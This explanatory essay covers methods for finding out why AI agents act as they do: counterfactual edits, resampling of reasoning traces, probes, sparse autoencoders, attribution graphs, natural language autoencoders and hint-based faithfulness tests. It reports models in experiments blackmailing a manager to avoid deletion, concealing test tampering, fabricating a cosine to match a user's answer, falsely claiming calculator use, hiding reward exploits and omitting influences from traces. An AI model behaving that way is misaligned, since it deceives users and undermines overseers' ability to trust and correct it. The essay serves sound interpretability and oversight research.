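Reusing the original random seed does not solve the problem. Once the edited run produces a different token, the remaining random numbers apply to different text, and the outcome depends partly on how the program turns random numbers into tokens.

A court could not find that the note more likely than not made the difference, but an engineer responsible for a thousand pumping stations would still want to do something about notes like this one.

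Even a large effect can leave the model's motive unclear. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed a manager who was about to delete it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that removing a single instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction was plainly a cause, but the model might have taken it as permission to be ruthless, as a cue to act out a story, or as a reminder of something it already wanted, and the rates are consistent with all three. *Model Incrimination* therefore uses reasoning traces to suggest possible motives, tests them by editing the environment, and accepts a conclusion only when several different experiments support it.

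### Counterfactual explanations for the people affected

People who have been refused a loan or hit by a van can't run these experiments, but a company can tell them the result of one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain automated decisions by describing a small change that would have led to a different outcome. They had three aims in mind: to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. To find such a change, a program looks for an altered case *x*′ that makes this sum small:

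λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first part measures how far the model's output *f*(*x*′) is from the desired output *y*′. The second part, *d*, is the distance between the altered case *x*′ and the real case *x*. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

Usually many different changes to the evidence would reverse a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 falls short by £10,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000, or with a debt of £5,000, or with an income of £44,000 and a debt of £7,000.

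The change in debt is the smallest in pounds. But incomes may vary much more among applicants than debts do, and Wachter and colleagues suggest adjusting for this. If incomes typically vary by £20,000 and debts by £4,000, the £10,000 rise in income is half the typical variation in income, while the £5,000 cut in debt is 1.25 times the typical variation in debt. Measuring distance this way puts the income explanation first without any change to the lender's model.

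The best choice also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who plans to reapply needs to hear about something she can change, while someone who wants to contest the decision needs to hear about anything that shouldn't have counted, such as her postcode, even if she can't change it. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, add that an explanation should be a fact the listener didn't already know for certain.

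The company that chooses which explanation to give may have its own interests. The van's maker could truthfully tell the injured driver that the van would not have braked if the shadow had been fainter, or if a manager had not left out the radar. The first explanation makes the crash sound like bad luck, and the second might lead to a lawsuit against the company.

### Finding the sentence that fixed the outcome

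Investigators can also resample from the middle of a reasoning trace, to find out where the model settled on its decision. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for every sentence in 20 traces from a small DeepSeek model. The traces came from 10 maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after. They ignored reruns in which the model simply wrote a similar sentence again, and compared the final answers:

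importance = Σ *P*(*a*) × ln[*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. *P*(*a*) is the share of reruns that gave answer *a* without the sentence, and *Q*(*a*) is the share with it. If the sentence doesn't change these shares, its importance is 0. For the pumping station's rates of 72% and 80%, the importance is about 0.018.

The most important sentences, which Bogdan and colleagues call thought anchors, were typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea. Calculations were the most common sentences but mattered less, since an earlier plan had often made them inevitable. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13,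 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of answering correctly jumped. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

When a sentence is resampled, its idea can also reappear a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They tested this on a version of the blackmail experiment, with 20 traces from each of four models. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stayed out after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were more important.

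This is evidence against the obvious reading of the traces, that the models blackmailed the manager to save themselves. It isn't conclusive, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, because a network might represent something internally without stating it in the trace. The emails announcing the model's deletion also stayed in the prompt throughout, so that information could still have influenced the decision after sentences about it were removed from the trace.

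*Why did my model do that?* gives an example of the difference between editing a model's reasoning and changing the evidence. R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to tampering with a test. When asked about anything suspicious, R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs. Repeatedly removing sentences about the earlier copy from R1's reasoning cut the rate to 33.0%. Changing the note so that an employee had done the tampering cut it to 7.4%.

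Macar and colleagues also tested the common practice of writing new sentences into a trace by hand. Handwritten doubts about blackmail had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed. When the researchers instead resampled until a model expressed similar doubts in its own words, some of these sentences eliminated blackmail. An investigator who relied on handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that a model's reasoning did not affect what it did.

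In another experiment, they used resampling to study discrimination. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on résumés that were identical except for the name and email address. Traces almost never mention race or sex in such experiments. But the names changed how often the model wrote sentences about particular considerations, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, and these sentences affected the decision. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in treatment between Black women and White men, though the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

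Later studies suggest that models often settle on an outcome early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model often moves from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before its reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that four models' decisions about whether to refuse a request rarely changed after the first 20% of the trace. Resampling a later sentence would therefore rarely change the decision, so an investigator who starts near the end could miss the part that mattered.

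Resampling works best when the outcome could have gone either way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that works out a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning, so no step appears to matter. The problem of two sufficient causes also returns here, because a model that loses one important step can often recover the answer from the others, as *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with this problem.

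The number of reruns is another limit. At 100 reruns per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400. That is too slow for monitoring a model while it works, though investigators have more time after a serious incident.

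## Reading the network's internal activity

Reruns can show that the maintenance note made the pumping-station agent more likely to silence the alarm, but not how the network processed the note. It might have represented this one sensor as faulty, or it might have represented the station's alarms in general as a nuisance. The second would be more worrying, because the agent might then silence alarms from working sensors.

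Investigators can examine the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. A language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and each layer takes the list as input and adds to its values. Anyone with the model's parameters can rerun a stored transcript through it and save these lists. People can't interpret the numbers directly, so researchers have built tools to help.

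### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one thing in the activations. To build one for "the sensor is faulty", researchers collect activations from texts that describe a faulty sensor and from texts that don't, and train a set of weights to tell them apart:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the activation. The researchers check the probe on texts it wasn't trained on, then give it the activation from the moment the agent silenced the alarm. A high score means the activation resembles those from texts about faulty sensors.

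Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on models that answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint. The models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could identify this behavior even when it was hard to detect from the text, and some predicted it before the model had written any reasoning.

But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 when the text describes a faulty sensor and 0 otherwise, but the next layer gives it a weight of 0. A probe that reads this number will detect every faulty sensor, although the number has no effect on what the agent does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered information accurately even from representations that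 researchers had randomised.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations partway through the calculation. If *v* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, they can remove whatever the activation *h* contains in that direction (ablation) or add more of it (steering):

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

steering: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*

If the agent leaves the alarm on after researchers ablate "the sensor is faulty", that is good evidence that the network was using this information. If it still silences the alarm, the network may not have used the information, or may have stored a second copy elsewhere, like the van in which either of two sensors could trigger the brakes. Steering is weaker evidence about a past decision, because a strong enough push can change the output even in a direction the network barely uses. It helps to compare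 the result with that of an equally large push in a random direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes are only useful to an investigator who already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidates instead. They are needed because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

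*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

It is trained to rebuild *h* accurately while keeping almost all of the *f* values at zero. Each direction *d* is called a feature. The investigator puts in an activation and gets back the few active features and their strengths.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "faulty equipment". They check the label by testing how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage. Researchers can also ablate a feature or steer with it, as they would with a probe's direction.

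The dictionary of features that an autoencoder learns is partly arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, cite work showing that autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features, and that randomised autoencoders match trained ones on some standard tests. A convincing label for a feature is therefore not enough to show that the network uses that feature in its calculations.

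### Attribution graphs

Even a correct list of features doesn't show how one feature led to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace these connections. They train a replacement for most of the network's units, built from features that are rarely active and easier to label. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the replacement is trained to predict the units' output, so it can take their place in the calculation.

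The replacement is only approximate. In a small 18-layer model, the best version picked the same next token as the original for 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the replacement and the original as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. The combination gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

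With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, like the braking score that added up camera and radar signals. One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activity times the weight of the connection between them. A program draws these contributions as a graph from the prompt to the output, then removes the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group and label what remains.

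The researchers then need to test the graph on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path went directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step, since the prompt still contained "Dallas".

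### A calculation done backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model had no calculator and couldn't work out the cosine directly. The user mentioned that they had solved the problem by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 and arrived at the user's answer.

In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. These fed into features that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8". The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to it. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.)

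To check this, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing those for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working consistently ended at the new one. They also tried a problem that used the square root of 0.64 instead, which the model could calculate. The graph showed the model calculating this, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

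In a third version, with the hard cosine but no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, though the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation their method had missed.

Rerunning the model with a different suggested answer would have been enough to show that the suggestion determined the result, but the graph also shows how. With only the reruns, an investigator might have thought that the model estimated the cosine honestly and then rounded towards the user's answer, which would be a milder fault than inventing the cosine.

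But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and they acknowledge that real audits are harder. The graph also doesn't show why the model paid attention to the user's answer, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. An engineer would need to know that to stop the model from working backwards.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They write that failing to find a dangerous mechanism should reassure people only very modestly, because the method could easily have missed one.

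A graph can also be wrong even when it reproduces the model's output perfectly. Suppose a network produces an output only when *a*, *b* and *c* are all present. It first checks for *a* and *b*, then combines the result with *c*. A replacement that checks for all three in a single step gives the right output in all eight cases but leaves out the intermediate step. Training may favour this version because it rewards using few active features, and the shortcut uses fewer. Interfering with the intermediate step in the original network would expose the error, but only if someone thought to look for that step.

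Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if several values of it fit the available evidence equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations of networks have this problem. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent future failures, but less so for a court that wants to know why a particular failure happened.

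### Turning activations into sentences

Interpreting an attribution graph usually takes a trained person an hour or two. Newer tools, such as the activation oracle, produce sentences instead. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the oracle as an adapted copy of the model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. An investigator could give it the agent's activation from the moment of the alarm and ask, "Does the agent think the sensor is faulty?" But the question is leading, and the oracle's answer might be only a guess.

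Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because nobody asks them a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them in pairs. One language model, the verbaliser *V*, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second, the reconstructor *R*, has to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the error:

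error = ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

If *R* can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Trained pairs recover about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable English, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and the descriptions mostly stay readable after that.

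In one case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been an attempt to deceive the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

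The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description of its internal activity at the end of the first line mentioned that the second might end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The steering worked about half the time, making the model end the second line with "mouse" or "house".

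### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. These rules of thumb come from statements about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for statements about the model's reasoning.

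Training doesn't remove the invented details because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's score measures only whether the description contains enough to rebuild the activation and doesn't penalise false additions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds evidence that even closely matching a set of activations may not reproduce the behaviour they led to.

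Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen slowed the increase by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description.

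In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another language model as a judge to reward true statements in the descriptions and penalise false ones. Doing this in a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and hedged. The judge could check only what the descriptions said about the text, so it is unclear whether their claims about the model's supposed thoughts also became more accurate.

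### Whether the tools help investigators

The best results for natural language autoencoders come from models deliberately trained to hide something. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with the model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the underlying cause without seeing any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

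The tool can also help detect when a model suspects a test without saying so, which is a problem for reruns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and found them in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and in seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the rate. But in a blackmail test, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model's own text did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

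The results are much less encouraging for ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up the relevant fact and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

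Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. An ordinary cause, like the maintenance note, is already in the transcript. They also examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had found the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, better translation won't help, and investigators will still have to rerun the decision.

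Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change anything, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Investigators can make changes, so if a description mentions nuisance alarms, they could try a new edit or ablate the relevant feature. The tools are harder to rely on when no experiment can check them, as with some of the questions Anthropic has asked about the unspoken reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.

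### Building models to be interpretable

For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of this work by having developers use models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

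Against the usual objection that such models are less accurate, Rudin argued that they often lose no accuracy on data such as criminal records, where each input already means something. Her main example was COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that may draw on more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate. She also argued more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

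Nobody can write a language model as three rules. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, instead trained a model called Steerling-8B so that people can trace part of its calculation. It has eight billion parameters and learned by filling in masked words. For any passage it writes, it provides three kinds of attribution:

- **Input attribution** estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask. Steerling saw masks constantly in training, so they are a more natural baseline than a black picture is for a driving system.
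- **Concept attribution** divides the score for each output word exactly into contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. The concepts include over 33,000 that the developers named in advance and others that the model learned for itself.
- **Training data attribution** finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. The developers don't claim that these passages caused it.

On average, concepts account for about 88% of the size of these scores, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts, which someone would still have to interpret. Names can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concepts' contributions to the output are exact, but an ordinary neural network determines which concepts are active.

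Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. The developers' experiments with smaller models are a better test. In those, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. If this continues to hold, larger interpretable models should be practical, but Steerling is far less capable than the models that companies now use as agents.

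Madsen and colleagues also address the problem that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input, as with the loan models, some of which relied more on income and others more on debt. They keep the list of concepts and the mask the same every time they train a model. Two versions of Steerling might still rely on different concepts, but people could at least compare them in the same terms.

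Rudin sees an opportunity in the abundance of equally good models, since developers can look for one that is easy to understand. Having a choice also means they may have to justify the model they pick. If a lender's model relies on postcodes and an equally accurate one would not, a faithful explanation of a refusal won't answer an applicant who asks why the lender chose that model.

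## Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

An investigator asking why the pumping-station agent silenced the alarm would probably start with its reasoning trace, which is already in the transcript and takes no special tools to read. Suppose the agent wrote, "The maintenance note reports false readings from this sensor, so I'll silence the alarm." It might have left out something that influenced the decision more, such as the manager's instruction to ignore nuisance alarms. Or it might have silenced the alarm no matter what it had written beforehand.

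Researchers test whether traces leave things out by planting a known influence in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. They test whether a decision depends on the trace by changing the trace and seeing whether the decision changes too.

### The hint experiment

The usual test for omissions goes as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
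3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer on 300 of 1,000 questions, and the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint on 210 of those 300. The acknowledgement rate is 70%. The other 700 questions are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer and there was no obvious reason for the trace to mention it.

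In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever answer the model had picked.

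In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length and apparent care did not show that it was faithful.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models from nine developers, with 498 exam questions. Young gave the models hints, for example that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was right, that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, or that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. Hints like these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9%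 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

Models acknowledged the hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's hint in 53.9%, and the hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. If agents behave similarly, accident investigators have a problem. An agent at a pumping station is much more likely to be influenced by a manager's casual instruction or its own earlier decision than by a stolen document, and traces most often omitted those kinds of influence. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

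The experiment can make traces look less faithful than they are. Almost any change to a prompt can shift an unsure model's answer, and with only four options, the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. In that case, a trace that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful traces, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. With no options to choose from, the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

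The wording of a hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to notice and mention. The model may also have changed since the earlier test, and the two studies graded the traces differently.

### What the final answer leaves out

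Many products show users only the final answer and hide the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which a model followed a misleading hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the trace mentioned. The most extreme example was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where the hint appeared in 93% of the traces but in none of the 819 answers.

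Young counted mentions by searching for keywords, which is crude. The keywords for hints about an earlier answer include "consistent", which a model might use for some other reason. A trace runs to thousands of tokens, so it is more likely than a short answer to contain a keyword by accident. The real gap between traces and answers may therefore be somewhat smaller than the measured one, but it is still large enough that the water company should store its agent's traces as well as its messages and actions. A message to the night manager such as "Alarm silenced, sensor fault" might leave out an influence that the trace mentions.

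### How the grader changes the score

Judging whether a trace acknowledges a hint can be difficult. A trace might contain the lines "The professor thinks the answer is C. Let me work it out myself," followed by a flawed argument for C. It includes the hint but presents the answer as independent work.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of grading the same 10,276 switched cases. A program that searched for set phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when three language models also judged the cases in which the program had found nothing. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

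The graders disagreed most about traces in which the hint was a professor's opinion. The combination of program and language models counted 97.3% of these traces as acknowledging the hint, while Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combination found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude did. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but many didn't identify the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

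The rankings also changed with the grader. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the combined grader and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A company could therefore advertise its model as the most faithful on the market by choosing a grader that favors it.

Young doesn't claim that any of the graders is correct, and recommends reporting a range. In an investigation, the right standard depends on what the trace is used for. If the water company's engineers plan to rerun the decision, a mention of the maintenance note is enough for them to know what to edit. If the company wants to present the trace as the explanation, the agent must have stated in it that it relied on the note, so the stricter grader is the better choice.

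### Whether the answer depends on the text

A trace could mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer, like a press release that a company issues after making up its mind. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by editing traces in several ways:

- **Truncation:** they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same, the model didn't need the rest of the text.
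- **Inserted errors:** they added a mistake to one step and let the model continue. If the mistake doesn't affect the answer, the model may not be relying on that step.
- **Paraphrase:** they reworded the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, something about the wording mattered besides what a human reader would understand from it.

One study found that models relied on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) adds that larger and more capable models appeared to be less faithful. One plausible reason is that a stronger model can solve more problems without writing anything down.

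In experiments from 2026, Scalena and colleagues tested how early models settle on an answer by cutting each reasoning trace after every sentence and measuring the model's confidence in its answer. They kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly helped the model answer. A Gemma 4 model from Google often settled after 13% to 23% of the text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the point where it had settled on it, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after that point. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% before and 72% after. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. That seems slightly too strong, since altering half the later numbers still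 changed the answer in 28% of runs, but the earlier text plainly mattered more.

The later text often contains doubts and rechecks that look like real deliberation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that they can reflect it. The researchers trained probes to read a model's current answer from its activations, and found that backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift. This finding and that of Scalena and colleagues can both be true, because Boppana and colleagues compared whole responses, whereas Scalena and colleagues looked at where such passages occurred within a response. A model that was really unsure early on might still add rechecks at the end that have no effect on its answer.

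Boppana and colleagues also found that the difficulty of the question mattered. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could detect the final answer long before a reader of the trace could have guessed it. Stopping the model once the probes predicted an answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by up to 30%, which suggests the model was using much more of what it wrote. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty.

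Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested difficulty by inserting errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model carry on. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the results were as follows:

| Task | Accuracy without inserted errors | Ignored the error | Corrected the error | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
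|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often an error in the written reasoning led to an error in the answer. The kind of error explains little of this. Numerical errors carried over into the answer 64.5% of the time on hard arithmetic, 16 times as often as on school maths.

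The split between ignored and corrected errors is much less certain. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to the language model that sorted the responses, the share of surviving answers it counted as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. A model that ignores an error probably didn't need that step, while a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has evidently used the text. An answer that survives an inserted error is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the trace.

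Even when part of a trace mattered, readers may not be able to tell which part. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote in one sentence that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in another that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important, but when the researchers resampled from before and after each one, the first made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

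The researchers then asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the measurement noise allowed. Special training helped a lot on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a right one. The experiment tested only AI systems, so it doesn't directly show how well people would do. But companies increasingly use such systems to review traces, because nobody has time to read millions of them.

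### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace by itself is not an explanation. They set four conditions for one that is faithful:

- **Relevance:** changing a step would change the conclusion.
- **Dependence:** the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses everything that was critical to the conclusion.
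- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Hint experiments provide direct evidence that traces often fail the completeness condition. To show that traces can also fail the relevance condition, Barez and colleagues point to traces in which a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment, so something other than the written steps must have produced the 13.

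Soundness seems out of place among the four conditions, at least for accident investigation. An agent might write, "All alarms at this station are a nuisance, so I'll silence this one." That is bad reasoning, but it is a good explanation if that is how the agent decided. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly and that soundness isn't strictly required, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The relevance condition also needs care, because a model that notices and corrects an altered step will reach the same conclusion even though it used the text.

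Barez and colleagues worry most about people who rely on a model's written reasoning, or trace, without checking it. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% treated the trace as an account of how the model worked and built their methods or safety arguments on it. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 14 of 37. They imagine a driverless car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign, while its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

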